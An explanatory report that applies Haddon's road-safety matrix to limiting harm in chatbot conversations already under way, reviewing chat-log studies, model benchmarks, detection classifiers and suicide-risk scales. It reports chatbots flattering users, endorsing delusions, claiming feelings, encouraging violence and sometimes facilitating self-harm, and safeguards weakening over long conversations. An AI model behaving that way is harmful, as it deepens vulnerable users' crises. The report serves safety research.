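# Limiting the severity of harmful chatbot conversations once they are under way

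## What road safety means by limiting severity, and how it applies to chatbots

Severity limitation means reducing the harm a dangerous event causes once it has begun, rather than preventing the event. The idea comes from road safety, where some measures, such as good brakes, help drivers avoid crashes, and others, such as seat belts, only reduce injuries when a crash happens.

The same distinction applies to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Character.AI that answer people's messages in ordinary language. Many people turn to them for company or for support in distress, and some of those conversations become harmful. A harmful interaction is under way when the user has shown signs of serious risk, such as describing a plan for suicide, or when the chatbot has given replies that make such a risk worse. Prevention has failed by then, but the chatbot and the company operating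 it may still be able to limit the harm.

### The harms

Self-harm, including suicide, has drawn the most attention. News stories from 2024 to 2026 described people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in a chatbot, in many cases over thousands of messages, and wrongful-death lawsuits followed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search the OECD's database of AI incidents for American cases of this kind, and found eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025. The database depends on what gets reported, so part of the rise may reflect greater press attention. In a self-report survey of 3,466 American adolescents, described in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

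Delusion works differently. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs over a long exchange. A chatbot that agrees too readily confirms a false belief, the user returns with a stronger version, and the chatbot confirms that too. Dohnány and colleagues, cited in *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm*, call this a "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* points to reports of users who believed they had uncovered a hidden truth or undergone a spiritual awakening, and spiralled into a mental health crisis.

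The remaining harms are violence to others and emotional dependence. The evidence on violence comes mainly from investigations and lawsuits. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns* (2026), a database entry with a machine-written summary, lists investigations in which popular chatbots helped users plan attacks. How much of the harm the chatbots caused, if any, is still disputed, and according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on that question. On dependence, the review of adolescents cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later reliance on generative AI, so the most attached users may well be people who were already at risk. Most of the evidence on what to do once harm is under way concerns self-harm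 and delusion.

### Haddon's matrix

For decades, road safety work focused on drivers' mistakes. William Haddon, an American physician and engineer who became the first director of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), thought this was the wrong emphasis. In the 1960s he devised the Haddon matrix, a grid in which each cell is a place to look for countermeasures. Its rows are the three phases of a crash (before, during and after), and its columns are the factors at work in each phase: the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. Later versions often split the surroundings into physical and social.

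The Iowa Department of Transportation's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* lists brake maintenance in the phase before the crash, seat belts and airbags in the crash itself, and the distance to a good trauma centre in the phase after it.

The grid also applies to harms that don't involve a collision. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, applied the same three phases to polio. Before there was a vaccine, parents reduced children's exposure to the virus by keeping them away from swimming pools during epidemics. Vaccination acts in the second phase, by preventing paralysis when exposure happens anyway. Treatment and rehabilitation belong to the third. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* equates the three phases with primary, secondary and tertiary prevention in medicine.

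In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, a lecture published in 1980, Haddon said that schemes like his matrix help people think about options but are not a formula for choosing among them. Murray, Watson and colleagues report in *Applying the Haddon Matrix in the context of work-related road safety* that critics also say the matrix predicts little and does not help separate the effects of several measures introduced at once.

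### Why the same crash can do less damage

The middle row is based on the idea that injuries come from a transfer of energy to the body, which Haddon argued a few months after the psychologist James Gibson did. Speed injures people only when the body has to absorb energy faster than its tissues can bear. Hugh De Haven had provided early support for this idea in 1942 with a study of people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. John Stapp later demonstrated it in experiments, including one in which he was properly strapped in and went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury.

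A moving car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, as Davis explains in *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety*, so a small increase in speed can add a lot of energy. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Speeds on Drivers and Vehicles* (2021), engineers crashed three cars of the same model into the same kind of barrier at different speeds. The dummy's readings indicated a 15% risk of serious injury to the driver at 40 miles per hour, 59% at 50, and 78% at 56, although a car carries only about twice as much energy at 56 as at 40.

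Lower speed reduces the energy in a crash. The crumple zone at the front of the car deforms and absorbs energy that would otherwise reach the occupants, but an engineer told Consumer Reports that the structure must also be stiff enough to keep the cabin intact. Seat belts hold people inside the car and spread the force over a longer time and a larger part of the body. According to the WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), wearing one cuts an occupant's risk of death by up to half.

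These measures account for most of the lives that vehicle technology has saved. NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* attributes more than 330,000 of these to belts and another 123,000 to airbags and collapsible steering wheels. These devices, which protect people when a crash is not prevented, account for nearly three quarters of the total.

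Such devices also work without anyone knowing why the crash happened. Baker and Haddon observed that an airbag protects the occupant whether the cause was a drunk driver, an inexperienced one, a burst tyre or ice. They concluded that people should choose countermeasures by how much loss they prevent, regardless of how important a cause they address. This may be the most useful lesson from road safety for chatbots, since an operator can rarely tell from a conversation what first put the user in danger.

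### Three factors of harm

Road researchers put the distinction into a formula. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, wrote the expected number of injured people as a product: the amount of traffic, times accidents per unit of traffic, times injured people per accident. The chatbot version is

expected harm = number of conversations × chance that one turns harmful × average severity once it has.

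If 1 in 100 of 10,000 conversations turns harmful, with an average severity of 6 on an invented scale from 0 to 10, the expected harm is 100 × 6 = 600 points. Halving either the chance of harm or the average severity reduces the total to 300 (50 × 6 or 100 × 3). Halving both reduces it to 150 (50 × 3).

The arithmetic assumes that the prevented conversations are of average severity. Suppose that 50 of the 100 harmful conversations score 2 and the other 50 score 10, which still averages 6. A filter that stops only the milder half removes 100 points instead of the 300 the formula predicts, leaving 500. Average severity rises from 6 to 10, although no conversation got worse. A change in average severity therefore has to be interpreted together with the change in the number of cases.

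The factors sometimes change together. Speed raises both the likelihood of a crash and its severity, which is why the WHO estimates that a 1% rise in mean speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%. A safety device can also change how people behave. Ryerson, Long and colleagues (2020) recount in *Safety at the edge* that cars with anti-lock brakes were 24% more likely than versions without them to be in crashes that killed their own occupants, partly because drivers who trusted the brakes drove in worse conditions. Users might likewise bring more serious problems to a chatbot that seems safe.

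### What a chatbot reads before it replies

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Before each reply, the model receives the operator's standing instructions, the earlier messages from both sides, and the user's newest message, which together are called the context. The model uses this context to calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

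A conversation does not normally change the model itself. The context carries over from one reply to the next, and it includes the chatbot's own earlier replies. If the chatbot agreed ten messages ago that the neighbours are spying on the user, that agreement is now part of what it reads, which makes a similar reply more likely. Long conversations do weaken safeguards in tests. Because replies depend on context, operators can also change how a chatbot continues by changing what it reads, without retraining it.

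Some chatbots draw on context that isn't visible in the chat, such as notes saved from earlier sessions or pages from a web search. Someone who reads only the transcript can therefore misjudge why the chatbot replied as it did. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which studied warnings shown to users during a chat, used a second model to check transcripts for harm and had to specify that the chatbot might have had information from outside them.

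### The matrix for a chatbot

With the chatbot in place of the vehicle, the grid looks like this:

| Phase | Person | Chatbot | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation turns harmful | Existing distress, age, isolation | Training and instructions against harmful replies | Age limits, laws, access to ordinary care |
| While harm is under way | Willingness to pause or to talk to someone else | De-escalation, session friction, referral | The operator's detection system, a relative nearby |
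| Afterwards | Recovery and treatment | What the chatbot carries into the next session | Handoff to a human, follow-up, review of the incident |

De-escalation covers replies meant to lower the user's distress, conviction or intent without endorsing a harmful belief or plan. Session friction is anything that slows, interrupts or ends a session, from a break reminder to a closed conversation. In a referral, the chatbot tells the user about help elsewhere, such as a crisis line or a trusted person. In a handoff, it connects the user to a human who takes over. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot that passes suicide risk to clinicians. A handoff often starts while the user is still in danger, but it belongs in Haddon's last phase because he included rescue there, such as an ambulance journey. Follow-up means finding out later how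 the person is and whether the help arrived.

Some measures belong in more than one cell. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services, and to suggest a break to child users every three hours, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. Because the break reminder is triggered by elapsed time, it serves as prevention for most children but as friction for a child already in trouble.

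Much of the existing effort belongs in the top row. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* counted the technical measures used across published studies. The most common, used in 12 studies, was further training on selected text, which happens before anyone uses the chatbot.

Haddon also divided measures throughout the grid into active ones, which need the person to do something each time, and passive ones, which protect without any action. Haddon held that passive measures generally work much better, and the early history of seat belts supports this. Baker and Haddon reported that warning buzzers in 1972 cars made no substantial difference to belt use, while locks that kept the car from starting until the front occupants buckled up raised belt use from about a quarter of drivers to about half. More recently, Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues, in *Application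 of a Modified Integrated Safety Chain Using In-Depth Crash Data*, examined the crashes of 400 injured drivers and judged that systems that intervene on their own would do more than systems that only warn. In a chatbot conversation, a referral is an active measure, since a person in crisis has to make the call. A handoff requires less of the user. Closing the conversation requires nothing, but it protects only until the user opens another one.

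Automatic protections can also cause harm. Ryerson and colleagues recall that the designers of early airbags assumed the occupant would be an adult man sitting upright, and the bags killed children and shorter women in the front seat. Abruptly ending a chatbot session might likewise interrupt one user's spiral but leave another user alone at the worst moment.

### Where the comparison strains

Haddon could focus on a single agent, energy, which engineers could measure and which the body can withstand up to known limits. The closest equivalents in conversation are distress, conviction and intent, but these can only be inferred from what a person writes. Nobody knows how much agreement from a chatbot a vulnerable user can take before it harms them.

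Haddon also insisted on distinguishing the agent from whatever carries it, as malaria researchers distinguish the parasite from the mosquito. A chatbot can be both. When it passes on a method of self-harm that exists elsewhere, it is a carrier, much like a car. Unlike a car, a chatbot in a delusional spiral produces some of the harmful material itself, in response to the individual user. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* warns that the exchange can become the mechanism of harm.

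The line between preventing and limiting harm is also unclear, because a single reply can do both. Suppose a user writes that life is pointless and asks how many pills would be fatal. A reply that withholds the number and asks whether the user is safe tonight limits a crisis already under way, and it may also prevent a suicide attempt. Whether the reply counts as limiting or preventing depends on whether we are counting dangerous conversations or suicide attempts.

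The largest difference between car crashes and harmful chatbot conversations is how quickly the harm occurs. The forces in a crash cause damage in well under a tenth of a second, and Haddon proposed reserving the word "injury" for damage that shows within 48 hours. Harm from a chatbot can build up over weeks, as a disease does, with no single moment of impact. The phases then describe the state of a conversation, which can worsen, recover and worsen again. The Integrated Safety Chain, a newer road model that Fitzharris and colleagues adapted, fits this pattern better than the original grid. It divides the approach to a crash into stages of rising urgency, and the aim at each stage is to bring the driver back to normal driving. The slower pace may also make it easier to see ways to limit the harm. Haddon suspected that if crashes unfolded as slowly as smallpox, the opportunities to make them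 less severe would long have been obvious to everyone.

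## How harmful conversations get worse

Chatbot conversations usually turn harmful gradually. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most cases of psychosis associated with chatbots begin with harmless everyday use, after which the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs over time. The most detailed record of this process comes from chat logs that people gave to researchers.

### What 19 users' logs contain

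*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of the users came from a support group, and journalists referred others. At least half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 or fewer messages, but the longest had 5,067. Where the logs identified the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

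The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing a kind of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, score from 0 to 10 how well each message fitted each code, using the three previous messages as context. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those concerning harm.

Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of 560 test items, for a kappa of 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters' kappa among themselves was only 0.613. But Gemini's errors were mostly items it flagged and the human majority did not. Among the 280 items drawn at random, it flagged 49 and the human majority flagged 25, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high.

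Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages according to one part of the paper and more than 80% according to another. The chatbots also attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, although human raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 test examples that Gemini had flagged for this.

The figures on sentience are more reliable, since raters confirmed 13 of 14 flagged examples. Chatbots claimed or implied feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and in every log but one. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

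Such messages were also more common in long conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. This comparison can't show that affection kept people talking, because long conversations have more messages left at the same relative position. Halfway through a 1,000-message conversation, 500 messages remain, compared with 10 in a 20-message one. Affection may prolong conversations, long conversations may give affection time to develop, or lonely users may tend to have conversations that are both long and affectionate.

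### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers checked by hand every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

Replies to violent messages were worse. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a mix-up of the two figures.) One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards.

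These rates are based on very few people. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The hand check covered the users' messages but not the chatbot's replies. In the test sample, raters confirmed only 3 of 10 flagged examples of facilitating self-harm, and 3 of 10 for violence, so the true rates could be much lower. Such failures clearly occurred, however, and one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The matched simulations in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) suggest that delusion may itself weaken a chatbot's response to distress.

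### The same conversations with other models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 18 users to find out how other models would have replied. It is a replay test, which gives a model a recorded conversation up to some point and scores the model's next reply.

The team cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and selected 589 that clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours. Five of the behaviours are sycophantic, four are delusional, three are relational (such as expressing romantic interest), two facilitate harm and two discourage it. At each user turn, the tested model read the real conversation so far and wrote one reply. This reply was not added to the conversation, so at the next turn the model read the original chatbot's reply instead. GPT-5.1 served as the LLM judge, scoring the tested model's replies against a written rubric.

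The table shows results for nine of the 16 models tested, as percentages of replies in the conversations selected for each behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
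| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

The original chatbots did worse than the rest partly because the team chose stretches of conversation in which they had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet only 50.3% of its new replies showed delusional behaviours, compared with 86.2% of the originals. The original chatbots may also have had saved memories or operator instructions that the test lacks.

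The rate of delusional behaviours varied widely between models, from 11.2% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70.0% for Grok 4.20. A model can also avoid making matters worse and still do little to limit the harm. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm less often than any other model.

Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 mini showed fewer delusional behaviours than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano (18.0%) or the full GPT-5.4 (15.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed more (64.1%) than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%). Newer models were not always better either. OpenAI's rate rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% with GPT-4o before falling sharply with GPT-5.4.

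Extra reasoning before each reply lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 2.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Qwen3.5-397B, a larger Qwen model whose reasoning the team could read, often justified continuing the conversation by treating it as role-play or creative writing. Operators therefore can't assume that upgrading the model will solve the problem.

### The effect of a long history

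Moore and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with more of the original conversation placed before each stretch. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, and this rose to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added.

A long history usually contains more bad replies, which might explain the change, so the team ran a regression that accounted for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and relational ones by about 6, and lowered the discouragement of harm by about 4. Sycophancy and the facilitation of harm showed no clear change.

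The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% is somewhat uncertain because the self-harm results come from 40 stretches of conversation from six users. Some of the rise may also reflect which conversations ran long, since only stretches with 350 earlier messages available could enter the longer test.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might refer a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation give a reply that violates its safeguards. That October, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. In May 2026, it still called recognising risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

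Models differ in how they respond when a user's mental health declines slowly. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. In the messages, a stressed and isolated user moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Three Claude 4.5 models began to treat the situation as a mental health problem between days 3 and 6. Six others did so only from day 21 onwards, and four never did.

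Recognizing a possible problem did not guarantee that a model would protect the user either. GPT-5.1 Instant raised the possibility of a mental health problem on day 7 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Every model received the same user messages, so the differences in responses came from the models, although each model went through the script only once.

### The feedback loop

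The leading explanation for why harmful conversations escalate is a feedback loop. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) traces this loop to how developers train chatbots. Human raters score sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. People tend to prefer replies that confirm what they already believe, so the model learns to validate users' beliefs.

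When a user suspects their neighbours of spying and the chatbot agrees fluently and confidently, the user becomes more certain, and perhaps more attached to a companion that seems to understand. If the user also withdraws from sceptical friends, they have fewer chances to check the belief against anyone else's view. The user then returns with a stronger claim. With both that claim and its own earlier agreement in the context, the chatbot is likely to go further in its next reply.

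Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 short conversations in which copies of GPT-4o mini played both user and chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other, but the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

The rival explanation is that these users would have become just as delusional anyway. People have built delusions around radio and television without those technologies necessarily causing them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared the two explanations using the same 19 users' logs. Its statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier delusional message makes this more likely, but its effect fades with every turn. The effects accumulate when new delusional messages arrive before the effects of old ones have faded.

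| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strength and accumulated influence are measured in log-odds, so each additional point multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs significantly worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom), which favours the loop over the rival explanation.

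A user's delusional message affects the chatbot strongly but briefly. The chatbot's own replies affect it less at first, but for longer. Five turns later, about a quarter of their effect remains, while the effect of the user's message is almost gone. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going.

### How well the evidence supports the loop

Even this analysis shows only that one side's messages help to predict the other's. A week without sleep could produce a similar pattern by making a user more delusional and changing what the user asks for. The labelling may also strengthen the pattern, because the model that annotated each message read the three before it and may have given neighbouring messages similar labels.

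The logs are also a selection of severe cases. The users volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The researchers had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so the logs can't show whether flattery or claims of sentience are less common in those users' conversations.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides a rough base rate for ordinary use. About 1 in 1,300 of the Claude conversations it analyzed (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations among them.

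*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of users simulated by a language model. One group imitated Reddit users who often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and the other imitated matched users who did not discuss mental health. Over 34 turns with a chatbot, delusion-related language increased in the first group and stayed level or declined in the second. The increase was much smaller when the researchers made the chatbot adjust its replies to the current level of such language.

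That last result is the closest thing to an experiment on the loop, because the researchers changed the chatbot's behaviour and observed what followed. It would be unethical to let a chatbot reinforce real people's delusions as a test, but a simulated user may not respond as a person would, and a change in language is not necessarily a change in belief.

Taken together, the studies make it likely that chatbots help sustain delusions in some vulnerable people, but they do not show how often or by how much. An operator can still interrupt a worsening conversation without knowing whether the user or the chatbot started it.

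### Where there is a chance to intervene

The earliest chance to intervene comes when a user first voices an implausible belief. That message's influence on the chatbot fades within a few turns unless something renews it, so a reply that does not endorse the belief may keep the loop from starting. But early signs are faint. Some of the logged spirals began as fiction or role-play, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 raised mental health and advised disengaging on day 3, Sterna and colleagues considered the response premature.

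Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, its own replies become the most persistent influence on the conversation, so they are an obvious target for intervention. The operator could have the chatbot correct what it said, or change what it reads before the next reply. Mehta and colleagues argue that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, because some harmful replies are inevitable among billions of messages a week.

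Declarations of love and claims of sentience are worth acting on too. They are easier to detect than a gradual change in belief, and they tend to occur in long conversations, where safeguards may be weaker. If they are a sign of trouble rather than a cause, suppressing them would not be enough, but detecting them could still prompt a closer look at the conversation.

A disclosure of suicidal or violent thoughts is the clearest and most urgent signal, but it may come after hundreds of messages, when the model is less likely to respond well. This is a reason not to leave the response entirely to a model with the whole conversation in its context.

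The last opportunity comes between conversations, since a new one normally starts with an empty context. But saved memories and users can both carry old material into it. One person in the logs asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

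## Detecting harm under way and deciding how strongly to respond

An operator can use these chances to intervene only if it notices them. The user may not ask for help, and the chatbot may be part of the problem, so operators can run separate software that looks for signs of risk and triggers a response. That response can range from a change of tone to a call to the emergency services, depending on how serious the danger looks and how likely a false alarm is.

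### Where the signs appear

Sometimes a single message is enough to show danger, such as "I'm going to kill myself tonight." Most messages are harder to interpret alone. An engineering student and someone planning a suicide could ask about the height of a bridge in exactly the same words.

Other signs appear only over a whole conversation. A user might mention sleeping badly, then losing a job, then finding a new home for the dog, without writing any single sentence that would raise an alarm. In a delusional spiral, the sign is often the user's growing certainty. They may first see a neighbour's odd look as a signal, and later as part of a plot. The chatbot's replies are also evidence. If it has begun to agree that the plot is real, the conversation needs attention even when the user sounds calm.

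Danger can also build up across separate conversations. Suppose a user writes on Monday about wanting to hurt a colleague, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask how to find out where someone parks. Nothing from Monday is in the new chat's context, so the question looks ordinary. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this problem and a partial solution. Any solution requires keeping some record of what the user wrote before, which reduces the user's privacy.

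### Classifiers and the chatbot's own judgement

The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score how well text fits a category such as suicidal intent. The operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags everything that scores above it. Recall is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous. A lower threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

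A list of keywords, the crudest detector, would flag "this exam is killing me" and miss "you won't have to put up with me after Friday". A language model can use the wording and the surrounding messages, but it can still flag too much, as Gemini did in the chat-log study.

The chatbot can also judge the danger itself. It has the conversation in its context and, unlike a classifier, can ask users what they meant. But a chatbot that has agreed with a user's delusion for 200 messages is in a poor position to recognise it as one.

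A separate classifier has no earlier replies to stay consistent with, but if it is built on the same model as the chatbot, it may miss some of the same harms. Operators can also use both the classifier and the chatbot to detect harm, and act when either flags a conversation. This catches more cases but also produces both sets of false alarms.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the general memory that personalises its replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much of the past to consider, and for how long. If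 a user made a threat on Monday and asked about parking on Thursday, a summary would let ChatGPT take the threat into account when answering.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of earlier warning signs within a single conversation. In its own tests, safe responses increased by these amounts:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
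| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The test conversations imitated difficult, high-risk situations. OpenAI published the improvements but not the rates before and after. If 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and in the first case most replies would still be unsafe. The tests also scored only ChatGPT's replies, so they can't distinguish between failing to detect the danger and detecting it but responding badly.

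Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The lower factuality score is a concern because an error in a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary described a novelist's plot as a real plan, ChatGPT might treat the novelist's innocent questions with suspicion for as long as OpenAI kept the summary. The average does not show whether the errors were mostly trivial or occasionally serious.

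### How many users show signs of danger

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of warning sign were on ChatGPT:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the rows can't be added to get a total. 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people.

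OpenAI said these estimates were initial and warned that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. In its May 2026 announcement, the company described high-risk cases as rare but gave no new percentages.

### Why most alarms may be false

When a danger is rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

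Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 15,000, are at risk. Its detector catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags either 1% or 0.1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented.

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk whom it flags | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Other users whom it flags | 99,850 | 9,985 |
| Share of flags that are real | 12% | 57% |
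| False flags for each real one | 7.4 | 0.74 |

In general, the share of flags that are real is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of users at risk, *r* is the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate among everyone else. At the 0.07% that OpenAI estimated for psychosis or mania, a detector with 1% false alarms would be right only about 6% of the time.

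The last row of the table shows 7.4 false flags for each real one, so responding to every flag does more good than harm only if the response helps a person at risk more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts someone who is not. A gentle question about how the user is feeling probably meets that standard. Sending the police to every flagged user would mean almost 100,000 needless visits a week, and almost 10,000 even at the lower false-alarm rate. Weak evidence can therefore justify a response that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, but an intrusive response needs much stronger evidence.

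Checking each flag a second time can give stronger evidence. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the real flags and only 5% of the false ones (these rates are also invented). In the 1% example, this leaves 12,150 real flags and about 5,000 false ones, so 71% of the remaining flags are real. But the two checks together miss 2,850 people at risk, compared with 1,500 for the first check alone. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make errors independently, though two programs reading the same ambiguous message may well make the same mistake.

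A detector that is rarely wrong about a single message can still wrongly flag many users. If it flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 of them a week has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm that week. The heaviest users would get the most false alarms even if they were no more at risk than anyone else.

False alarms can also make a problem look more common than it is. The detector with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 1.1% of all users, so an operator that counted flags would estimate the prevalence at more than seven times the true figure of 0.15%.

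### The Columbia scale

So far the calculation has treated users as either at risk or not, but risk comes in degrees. Clinicians often grade it with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of interview questions designed by Kelly Posner of Columbia University and colleagues. It divides suicidal thoughts into five levels, shown here with invented chat messages:

| Level | What the person reports | Example |
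|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead | "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up." |
| 2 | Thoughts of suicide, with no method in mind | "I keep thinking about killing myself." |
| 3 | A possible method, but no intent to act | "I've thought about how, but I'd never do it." |
| 4 | Some intent to act, but no detailed plan | "I don't have a plan, but I think I'll do it." |
| 5 | A detailed plan and the intent to carry it out | "I've decided how, and it'll be Friday." |

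The scale records suicidal behaviour separately, including actual attempts, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and preparations such as collecting pills or writing a note.

A short screening version has six questions. Everyone answers the ones about wishing to be dead, thinking of suicide, and past suicidal behaviour. Only people who report thoughts of suicide get the questions about method, intent and plan. Services commonly treat levels 1 and 2 as low risk, level 3 as moderate, and levels 4 and 5 as high. Suicidal behaviour in the past three months also counts as high risk, whatever the person says about their current thoughts.

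The scale depends on someone asking the questions. A classifier that assigns a level from a transcript has to infer the answers, and a user who never mentions a plan may still have one. A chatbot could get better information by asking the questions directly, although some users would hide their intent if they expected the chatbot to alert somebody. The levels also describe what a person reports at the time, which can change within hours.

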